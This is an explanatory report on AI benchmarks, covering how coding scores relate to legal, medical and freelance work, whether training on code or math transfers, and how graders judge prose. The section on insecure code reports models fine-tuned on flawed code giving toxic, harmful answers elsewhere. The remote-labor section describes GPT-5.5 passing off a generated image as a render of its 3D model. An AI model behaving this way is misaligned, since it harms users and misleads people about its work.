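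The analysis firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. A buyer who looked only at the software results would have passed it over. However, each field has only about 19 tasks on average, so the result for any one field is uncertain.

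Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5%, Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 68.6%, each with a margin of error of about 5 points. Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's software index, but it scored below at least two other Claude models on these tasks. The margins overlap, so chance could partly explain the order.

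### Whole paid projects

The tasks furthest from a coding benchmark are complete projects that a client has paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 such projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. They cover 23 categories of work, including product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took over 100 hours.

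An agent receives the client's instructions and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional.

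When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Better harnesses and larger budgets may account for part of the rise. Fable 5 had $150 per project, while the other two had $50, because it costs more to run. Mowshowitz highlighted a further large gain for Fable 5.2 in November.

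Two of these models have also taken the same coding tests:

| Model | Remote Labor Index | FrontierCode, 50 hardest tasks | SWE-Interact tasks with full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 13.4% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 48.0% |

Opus 4.8 is ahead on all three, which fits the idea of a general factor. But two models are too few to establish a pattern, and a lead of 2 percentage points on 240 projects is only five projects.

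Even where models rank in the same order on coding and other work, their scores on the two are very different. Opus 4.8 passed the tests on 85% of SWE-bench Verified but did acceptable work on only 8.3% of the freelance projects. Nobody could have estimated its success on freelance projects from its coding score alone. The gap doesn't mean it is ten times better at code, because the two benchmarks use different standards and contain tasks of different difficulty.

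Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that, among the projects failed by agents tested around its launch, 45.6% had poor-quality work and 35.7% were incomplete, for example because a video ended too soon. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. In a more recent failure, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and provide both a 3D model and a realistic picture of it. It made a crude model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that was not rendered from the model.

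METR's method, which measures how long a task a model can complete (its time horizon), does not work on the projects in the Remote Labor Index. In coding, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for models, but the success rate on these projects does not fall as they get longer. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they cannot do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. A model's time horizon on software tasks therefore does not predict how long a design project it can handle.

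The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require contact with the client. It also leaves out back-end development, the programming behind a website or app, because its web-based grading system could not easily handle it. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar benchmarks. They expect models that score higher to be more useful in practice, but consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that a model could take over a whole profession.

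Epoch AI tested models on its own work, which comes closer to a real job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against rubrics. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with an average of 65%. Fable 5.1 leads on software benchmarks but did no better than GPT-6 Astra here, although a small advantage could easily go undetected with only 11 tasks.

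### Choosing an assistant for legal or medical questions

A large gap in coding scores can help people rule out weak models even if they will never ask for code. If one model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks and another solves 80%, the second is probably newer, larger or better trained, and will probably also give better answers about a lease or a medicine.

A gap of a few points between leading models on a coding benchmark is a poor reason to prefer one for legal or medical questions. The leading models rank differently from field to field, and even between coding tasks. Claude also gave many wrong or outdated answers about voting despite its strong coding results.

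Tests in the relevant field are a better guide than coding scores, provided they resemble the user's own questions. A benchmark of corporate law tasks may do little to help a tenant with a broken boiler choose an assistant. The tenant could ask several assistants a question that a housing adviser has already answered, and compare their replies with the adviser's. A few such questions cannot measure small differences between assistants, but they can reveal one that invents a deadline or applies another country's law.

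Even a perfect ranking would not show whether the best model is good enough. Fable 5 had the highest automation rate on the Remote Labor Index in July 2026, but its work fell short of a professional's on 84% of the projects. A patient who asks an assistant about a dose needs to know how often it gets doses wrong, which its rank on a coding leaderboard doesn't show.

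## Whether training on checkable tasks improves other abilities

Coding scores tend to rise together with other scores, but that does not show whether training on code improves a model's other abilities. If it does, a test that contains only bug fixes also gives some information about how well a model writes letters or gives advice. Otherwise, a company can raise a model's coding score without improving its other abilities.

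To test whether training on checkable tasks improves other abilities, researchers change what a model trains on and then test it on something else. They have done this for both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, and later reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks.

### Code in pretraining

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained 64 small models, with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters, on different mixtures of text and code. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion tokens of about nine-tenths text scored 8.8% higher on tests of reasoning in ordinary language than one trained on 400 billion tokens of text alone (a relative gain, so a score of 50% would become about 54%). A model that began with equal parts code and text and then continued mostly on text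 gained almost as much on reasoning, and also did about 4% better on factual questions.

In a separate comparison of six mixtures of code and text, reasoning scores peaked at 25% code, 3.4% above those of a model trained without code. Factual knowledge scores fell as the share of code rose, because programs contain little information about subjects such as history. Compared with the model trained without code, they were 3.4% lower at 25% code, 31% lower at 75% and 86% lower with code alone.

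Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, found a similar split in models with about 374 million parameters. They trained some models with code replacing part of the text and others with code added to a fixed amount of text. More code helped with arithmetic and with turning sentences into formal notation, but it could harm performance on grammar and world knowledge.

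A much larger experiment casts doubt on the gains in reasoning. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, assembled about 10 trillion tokens and separated standalone programs from pages that mix code with explanation, such as a worked problem in finance. They then removed only the standalone programs and replaced them with more of the other data. The model trained on the programs was far better at programming than the one trained without them, but its math scores were 14.38% lower on average. Its scores on simple word problems were almost the same, but its score on one set of olympiad problems was 47% lower.

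Zhao and colleagues suspect that earlier studies credited code with benefits that came from other material mixed in with it. Aryabumi and colleagues, for example, had counted web-page markup as code. They also compared code with text, whereas Zhao and colleagues replaced programs with extra mathematics. That extra mathematics may explain part of the advantage in mathematics of the model trained without programs.

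Small differences in the test can also change the result. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared training mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code and found that models trained on more code did better on some science and social reasoning questions but worse on physical reasoning. It warns that results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Most controlled experiments with verifiable rewards use mathematics. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models trained to reason in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* For most of the models that were good at mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other kinds of work.

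To find out why, they trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same math problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct answers. The other learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written examples, in this case a larger model's solutions.

| Test | Original model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4% | 87.8% | 85.0% |
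| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| HeadQA (medical exam questions) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |

The two copies were almost equally good at mathematics, but only one was still fit for general use. A math benchmark alone would have shown little of this difference.

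Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index. For each test, they divide the change in score by the original score, and then average these relative gains within a group of tests:

transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

The reinforcement-learning copy had an index of 29.3 on tests that need little reasoning. Nearly nine-tenths of that figure comes from CoQA, where the model's score almost tripled from a very low start. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. The model kept its general abilities, which is valuable, but the evidence that training on mathematics improved them is weaker than the 29.3 suggests.

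Other experiments give conflicting results on whether training on mathematics helps or harms programming. In one run in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), math training raised average puzzle scores from 9.07% to 21.13% but cut the average code score from 67.46% to 29.59%. Results also differ on how much training on mathematics improves other abilities. In *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues trained small models and found mathematics among the least transferable of six subjects, whereas *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found it the strongest source of transfer among four. The second result concerns calculated lower limits on accuracy, not test scores, so the two are not directly comparable.

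### Six subjects compared

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) took 3,000 checkable problems from each of six areas: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each on one area, and tested every copy on all six.

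The model improved at mathematics, code and science even when it was trained on another area. It improved little at logic, program prediction and tables unless it was trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already covered the first three subjects heavily, so almost any training in reasoning brought out what the model had already learned. Training on other areas also raised scores more on easy tests than on hard ones. A copy trained on all six areas together did about as well on each area as a copy trained on that area alone, or better, although it had six times as many training examples.

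When the smaller model was trained on a more difficult selection of math problems instead of an ordinary one, it scored higher on a set of competition problems (21.7% against 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval (73.1% against 82.3%).

### Checkable answers and good conversation

The most informative experiment on whether training on checkable tasks improves abilities such as giving advice or writing letters is by Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same learning method and number of prompts (5,000), varying only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. For some copies, the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. For others, it came from a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences between replies to score a whole reply.

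| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Math problems, checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Web questions, checked answers | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on checkable answers greatly improved models' replies to the open-ended requests in AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks measure how often a model judge prefers a model's reply to a rival's. But the gains levelled off well below those from chat training, and more checkable questions did not seem to help. Another model trained on 46 times as many web questions scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

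The copies trained on mathematics and on chat are less than a point apart on the HumanEval coding benchmark, but one scores twice as high as the other on AlpacaEval 2. Someone choosing between them by coding score would have no reason to prefer the one that is much better at conversation.

The reward model and the model judge may share biases, such as favoring long replies, which could explain the gap on Arena-Hard. The gap remained when Yin and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, so shared biases are less likely to be the whole explanation. The models were also small, and none of them trained on code.

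### Reinforcement learning on code

In an early experiment on code, *SWE-RL* (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct only on fixing software issues, and rewarded patches for their similarity to the human fix, not for passing tests. The model also got better at predicting what short programs do, with one score rising from 61.9% to 75.5%. Its general knowledge score barely changed, from 86.5% to 86.8%.

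After training, the model's score on a set of math problems rose from 63.2% to 73.7%. However, the original model had often given its answer in the wrong format. More lenient marking raised its score to 70.9% and shrank the gain from 10.5 points to 2.8, so much of the apparent improvement in math came from better formatting.

Newer and larger experiments point in different directions:

- The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) states that training in about 120,000 coding environments also improved other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning.
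- *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning limited to code and search did not improve results on three tests of general tool use. Training on invented everyday tasks, such as planning a trip under a budget, did. This comparison involved different versions of the model, so something besides the tasks may have contributed.
- In *Falcon-H1R* (2026), training on code alone gave the best coding scores but carried over to other subjects much less than training on mathematics alone.

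In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks. It improved on all six benchmarks tested, including SWE-bench Pro, where its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8%, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. Four of the six benchmarks appeared after the researchers had collected the training tasks, so simple memorisation is unlikely to explain the gains. All six involve code or a command line, so the experiment shows transfer between kinds of technical work but doesn't test whether the model got better at writing letters or giving advice. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks.

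They also cite earlier work by their group in which training a model on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised its SWE-bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. This makes it at least plausible that training on coding tasks could improve performance on office work.

### Shared habits and forgetting

One explanation for transfer is that the same reasoning strategies help with different tasks. After training on software issues, the *SWE-RL* model often reconsidered its first assumption, tried another approach or divided a problem into parts, even when it worked on math problems.

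Mehta and colleagues describe what their model learned as "a way of finishing work", which their reward directly encouraged. A solution's reward was the share of the requested checks it passed, so meeting 3 of 12 requirements earned 0.25, but a solution that failed even one existing test earned nothing. Before training, the model's typical failed attempt on the DeepSWE benchmark already passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. After training, the model was better at covering every requirement and at testing against the request instead of against its own code.

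The researchers compared attempts only on tasks that the trained model had newly solved, so they were bound to find improvements. Still, habits such as rechecking every requirement could be useful in other tasks. A model that does this is less likely to leave the rent reduction out of a tenant's letter, although it would have no test to run on the letter's tone.

Training may also bring out abilities that the model already had. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which even random or incorrect rewards improved math scores, particularly in Qwen models, although such rewards cannot have taught the models new mathematics. In their own work, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on all six subjects beat the original model on competition mathematics when each had one attempt per problem, but the original caught up when each had 64. But on one type of logic puzzle, the trained model could solve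 problems that the original could not, which looks more like new skill.

Training on one kind of task can also make a model worse at others, which is called forgetting. Huan and colleagues found that imitation usually changed a model's internal activity and choice of words more than reinforcement learning did, and they think this explains the damage. Their figures only partly support this explanation. On tests that need little reasoning, one measure of internal change was nearly the same for the reinforcement-learning copy (36.9) and the imitation copy (38.2) in the table above, but their average scores were 53.2% and 21.1%.

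Developers take steps to limit forgetting. For MiMo-V2-Flash, they trained separate specialist models and then trained a single model to learn from all of them. This last stage raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 67.8% to 73.4%, but its score on a creative writing test fell from 90.1% to 86.2%. The training covered much more than code, so code may not have caused the drop, but anyone looking only at the coding score would have missed it.

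### Insecure code and unrelated conversations

Training on code can also cause unwanted behaviour outside coding. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned several models on replies containing code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful replies to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

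Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so training on code alone does not explain it. Fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational did not have it either, so the code's apparent purpose seems to matter as well as its content. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the change as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training.

*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that even fine-tuning on harmless math problems made models misbehave more often in most cases, and that harder problems had stronger effects. It links the change to reasoning patterns that save effort.

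A pass rate would not reveal these changes, because coding benchmarks don't include unrelated conversations. Reward hacking, by contrast, happens during the task, so a careful reader of the model's work might catch it.

### What the companies do not publish

None of these experiments used the full training process of a leading commercial model. As Petty and colleagues note, the makers of many widely studied models do not disclose their training data. If a new Claude or GPT model gets better at both fixing bugs and writing legal memos, outsiders cannot tell whether training on code improved the memos or the company also trained the model on legal work.

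The controlled experiments have a milder form of the same problem. Most start from Qwen models, whose earlier training the researchers did not control, and Cheng and colleagues can only infer which subjects that training covered. The tests are also narrow. Medical exam questions and judged chat replies are about the closest they come to the advice people ask for, and no experiment on code training measured whether the training improved that advice.

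A direct test would be to train only one of two copies of a leading model on the coding tasks, then have experts compare both copies' work in law or medicine. Only the companies that own such models can run this test.

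## How work without a test suite is graded

A program can't grade legal or medical advice by running it, so comparing two models' advice requires a grader that can judge prose. Benchmark designers have tried several methods, from paying professionals to counting users' votes.

### Blind comparison by experts

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) relies on people who do the job being tested. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of them. One asks for a stage plan that a touring band can send to each venue. The published tasks take a professional almost seven hours on average.

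To grade a task, another professional from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one by a human expert and the rest by models. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. For the main results, each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about 50 weeks of full-time work at an hour each.

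The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Scores have since risen above 70%, according to *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which describes GDPval as approaching saturation.

Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. Choosing at random with no ties would produce 50% agreement. When OpenAI had other experts regrade work by GPT-5 that had lost, about 23% of their ratings preferred the model's version.

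Every loss also counts the same in a win rate. Experts most often judged GPT-5's losing work acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and they called about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

Appearance also affects the result. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files carefully, mainly for formatting faults, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Clients care about formatting, but the gain does not mean the model's reasoning improved. Experts could also sometimes guess which model they were grading, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

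Anyone who uses a model for this kind of work has to check it as well. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time needed by a professional who tries the model once and redoes the task if the result is not good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the model's working time, R is the time to review its work, w is its win rate and H is the time the professional needs alone. For GPT-5, H was 404 minutes, R was 109 and w was 39%. The model was about 90 times as fast as a person, so M was about 4.5 minutes. The expected time with the model is then 360 minutes, which makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast. Even a model that always won would make the professional only about 3.6 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes.

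### Model judges in place of experts

OpenAI also built an automatic grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. The grader was less accurate on work by strong OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. Averaging over many tasks removes most random error but not a preference for one company's models. The grader was also unreliable on 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as needing internet access.

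Artificial Analysis uses a panel of model judges for its own version of the benchmark. The judges compare two models' work without knowing which model produced which, and the results determine an Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that a model rated R₁ beats one rated R₂ is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. A 9-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1830 at its highest effort setting and 1753 at the next one down, so the setting can matter more than the choice between leading models. The ratings come from comparing models with one another, so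 they do not measure how often a model matches a professional.

No OpenAI model is among the top 15 entries, although OpenAI wrote the tasks. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra did not include a GDPval score.

A judge may also favour whichever answer it reads first, or second. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which grades GDPval work with a small Gemini model, balances the order so that this helps neither side. In a check with three small judge models from different companies, pairs of judges gave exactly the same verdict 72.3% to 77.2% of the time. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because all three judges could share a bias, such as favouring long answers.

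Using judges from several companies reduces bias towards any one company. For AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long business projects, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes panels of three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Only one judge grades each rubric item, and it is always the same judge, so that scores remain comparable between models.

### Rubrics and HealthBench

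A judge using a rubric has a narrower job than one choosing the better of two answers. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, with criteria written by physicians. Each criterion describes either desirable content, which earns points, or undesirable content, which loses them. The score is the net points divided by the maximum possible.

In this invented example, a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C:

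| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical help urgently | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Lists other warning signs, such as trouble breathing | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains how to take the temperature accurately | +3 | Met | Met |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Met | Met |
| Recommends a dose of medicine without asking the baby's weight | −6 | Met | Not met |
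| **Score** | **out of 20** | **9 (45%)** | **10 (50%)** |

Reply B scores higher even though it omits the advice that matters most. A weighted sum lets several small merits make up for a serious failure. FrontierCode's blockers prevent this in coding. Artificial Analysis has a similar rule for a benchmark of legal work, where a document with a material hallucination gets no credit.

Li and colleagues grade more strictly in JobBench. Its 130 tasks come from 35 occupations and were chosen from duties that workers said they would like to hand over to AI. JobBench groups its criteria into chains, and a model earns a chain's points only if it meets every criterion. A correct conclusion therefore earns nothing if a required step in the reasoning is missing. However, Li and colleagues kept only tasks on which their test agents, taken together, had passed more than 90% of the rubric. As with SWE-bench,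 this filter makes the grading more dependable but removes work that current agents cannot do.

Grading with a rubric takes many small decisions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's method to 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. It sent each criterion to GPT-4.1 in a separate request, for a total of 41,180 requests and a median of 12 per summary. The cost depends mainly on the judge. Grading a full run of JobBench cost $38 to $46 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.50 to $2 with Grok 4.1 Fast, and the two judges' overall scores were nearly the same. They may still have disagreed on individual criteria, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

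HealthBench's designers compared its judge, GPT-4.1, with physicians who had graded the same replies. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the physicians' 60,896 grades in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply.

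The judge achieved a macro-F1 of 0.709 on this comparison, where 1 is perfect. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" verdicts and one for "not met" verdicts. Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 is stricter than counting matches because physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. A judge that always answered "met" would therefore be right 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44.

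Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in grades, so replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would barely help. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and most of the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians agreed on clearly good or bad replies but disagreed on borderline ones.

Borgohain and Mariathas also found that missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer test questions could therefore make grades somewhat more consistent, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation. Clearer questions would also be less like those that patients ask.

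Rubrics are biased towards long replies. A reply that mentions everything a physician might have listed in the rubric will meet more criteria than a short one, even if a worried parent would find the short one more useful. Artificial Analysis therefore adjusts its HealthBench scores for length.

### Checking records after a conversation

Some conversations are meant to change something, such as a booking or an order, and a program can check the change. τ-bench, which the AI company Sierra released in 2024, grades customer service agents this way. One language model plays a customer, following written instructions. The agent being tested has a simulated company's policy and tools for looking up and changing orders. At the end, a program checks whether the company's database contains what it should and whether the agent told the customer any required facts.

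If a customer wants to exchange a keyboard, for example, the agent passes if the right keyboard ends up in the order, however it words its messages. This makes the most important part of the conversation as easy to check as code with a unit test.

Later benchmarks make the work harder. In τ²-Bench Telecom, the customer can also act, so the agent has to guide them through a repair. In τ³-Banking, the agent has to find the relevant rules in a large, disorganised collection of documents. EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA has 1,117 tasks in eight areas of business, and database queries check whether the agent succeeded.

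AutomationBench-AA also checks whether the agent has done any damage. It has 657 tasks in simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Artificial Analysis divides the checks for each task into objectives, which the agent has to achieve, and guardrails, which hold at the start and must still hold at the end. An agent that meets four of five objectives scores 80%, but breaking one guardrail reduces its score to zero. If the job is to send an invoice to one client, a guardrail might check that no other client receives it.

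A check of the final records still misses most of what the agent said. An agent could change the right order while insulting the customer, promising a discount that does not exist or repeatedly asking the same question. It could also read another customer's private details, which would leave the records unchanged. If the policy forbids a refund, the correct final database may be identical to the original, so an agent that never replied could pass unless the task also required it to explain something.

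### How well simulated users imitate people

A program can check the final records exactly, but the conversation that led to them depends on the simulated customer. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) measured how closely simulated users resemble people. They took 89 recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents, stopped each recording before each developer reply, and had four simulators write the next message. A model judge compared each message with the real one in content and style.

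The similarity scores ranged from 26.3 to 53.2 out of 100. The simulator from SWE-Interact scored 35.0, and the one from SWE-Together scored 51.3 even though its instructions included the developer's later messages word for word. All the scores fell when the simulators had to write three replies in a row. A score of 100 is unrealistic, because a real developer would not write exactly the same message twice. Kim and colleagues had to adapt SWE-Interact's simulator to tasks it was not designed for.

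A second experiment was more revealing. Kim and colleagues replayed each session with two versions of an agent. One had instructions to repeat the actions that had annoyed the real developer, such as committing code too early, and the other had instructions to avoid them. They scored each replay by the share of the developer's goals that the agent met, with an adjustment for the number of messages the user had to send:

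adjusted score = share of goals met × (real messages + 1) / (simulated messages + 1)

If the real developer sent three messages after the opening request and the simulated one needed seven, an agent that met every goal would score 4/8, or 0.5.

A realistic simulated user should make the considerate agent score higher. With three of the simulators, including those from SWE-Interact and SWE-Together, the considerate agent won only 50.6% to 55.6% of comparisons, too close to half to rule out chance. It won 66.3% with Kim and colleagues' own simulator, which tracks what the developer wanted and why.

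The simulators failed in different ways. A simple one that received only a list of goals asked for something before the real developer did in 77.5% of replays. SWE-Interact's simulator requested extra work in 70.2% of replays, and SWE-Together's passively accepted what the agent did at least once in 96.1%. Benchmarks that use different simulators may therefore reward different habits. For example, an agent that makes unwanted changes could do well with a passive simulated user and badly with an attentive one.

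These results concern developers. Simulated shop customers may be more realistic because their requests are simpler. But real customers can be confused, angry or mistaken, and a simulator that is too cooperative would make the agent's job easier than it is with real customers.

### Trials at work and votes by users

A field trial gives the model real work instead of a simulation. In a randomised trial such as METR's study of open-source developers, researchers randomly choose which tasks people may use AI for, then compare how long the two groups of tasks take. This measures the benefit to the worker directly, accounting for the time spent writing instructions and correcting mistakes. But a trial takes months, so newer models may have appeared by the time the results are available, and those results cover only the people, tools and models that took part.

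Epoch AI's tests on its own tasks are a smaller version of this approach, though Hong and colleagues report that the tests took more work than most standard benchmarks.

User votes are much cheaper. Usually, people see two answers without the models' names and choose the one they prefer, and their votes determine the models' Elo ratings. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports human ratings for AA-3D, in which a model turns a written brief into an interactive 3D scene. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 1318, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 1271. On the usual Elo scale, a 47-point lead means people would prefer Astra's scene to Fable's about 57% of the time.

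Votes suit a task like this because people can see whether a scene looks right. They are less reliable for advice. A tenant can tell which of two letters sounds more convincing, but may not know that one gives the wrong legal deadline. Voters may also reward answers that flatter them or agree with them. People who choose to vote on AI models may not ask the same questions as typical users.

Companies can also benefit from entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 13 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, twice the gap between first and third place on GDPval-AA.

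People's preferences can also change once they see more evidence. Kim and colleagues had 16 users of coding agents rank three agents and then read simulated replays of their own sessions with each. Afterwards, 14 changed their rankings, including 10 who changed their first choice. Because the replays were simulated, the new rankings were not necessarily better, but the original opinions were evidently not firm.

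### Running code compared with the alternatives

The table compares these methods with grading by running the code. Human judgement of finished projects, as in the Remote Labor Index, has much the same strengths and weaknesses as GDPval's expert comparisons. Proof-based grading is similar to running the code, but stricter.

| Method | Cost | Repeatability | Coverage | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
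| Running code | Computer time, usually seconds or minutes per answer | A rerun normally gives the same verdict | Behaviour that a test can check; SWE-bench covers about 3 of 23 job families | Good with thorough hidden tests, poor with weak ones |
| Blind expert comparison | Over an hour of a professional's time per comparison in GDPval | Two experts agree about 71% of the time | Almost any finished piece of work; GDPval covers about 11 of 23 job families | Experts can notice tricks, but good formatting can sway them |
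| Rubric and model judge | About $2 to $46 to grade a run of JobBench, plus experts' time to write the rubric | About as consistent with physicians as they are with each other in HealthBench | Work whose requirements experts can list in advance | Long answers can collect points, and a judge may favour its own company's models |
| Check of final records | Computer time, plus the work of building the simulation | The same records get the same verdict, but simulated users vary | Work that changes records, such as orders and bookings | Good for the outcome, poor for what the agent says |
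| Field trial | Weeks or months of staff time | Hard to repeat, since people and models change | Everything in the jobs studied, but few jobs | Hard to game, though people usually know when they are using AI |
| User votes | Little per vote, but a ranking needs many | Depends on who votes and what they ask | Anything users ask for | Poor against flattery, polish and repeated entries |

### The case for a narrow, exact measure

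A broad test loses much of its value if its grades are unreliable. GDPval's figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Suppose there are no ties, one piece of work is really better, and each expert independently recognises it with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability:

q² + (1 − q)²

For this to equal 71%, q must be about 0.82, so each expert picks the worse piece about 18% of the time. By the same reasoning as for false passes and false fails, these errors multiply a true lead by 1 − 0.18 − 0.18, or about 0.65. Detecting the smaller lead takes about 2.4 times as many comparisons as a perfect grader would need, and each comparison takes over an hour.

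With a good test suite, a developer who changes a model every week can find out overnight whether it has become worse at fixing bugs. If the score drops, the developer can open the failed tasks and see why. Other researchers can run the same tests, even years later, and get much the same result. A test suite doesn't measure tact or judgement, but its users know what it does measure. When a broad score changes, the cause could be the model, the judge or a shift in what voters prefer.

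An exact but narrow measure can predict broad ability better than a direct but noisy one. A measure with reliability ρ has a correlation of √ρ with what it is meant to measure. In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation between benchmarks in different categories was 0.68. If an exact coding score had that correlation with general usefulness, it would predict usefulness better than a direct measure with a reliability below 0.68², or about 0.46. A law professor's grade had a reliability of 0.58 in the 1968 study, so it would still be a better guide to an essay's quality than an exact measure with a correlation of 0.68.

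The argument is weaker for choosing between leading models, among which the correlation is probably lower. It also assumes that the narrow measure is exact. Datacurve estimates that the faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro shrank a true lead to about 68% of its size, barely better than the 65% for GDPval's experts. DeepSWE's tests kept about 99% of the lead, so the advantage comes from carefully written tests, not from automatic grading in general.

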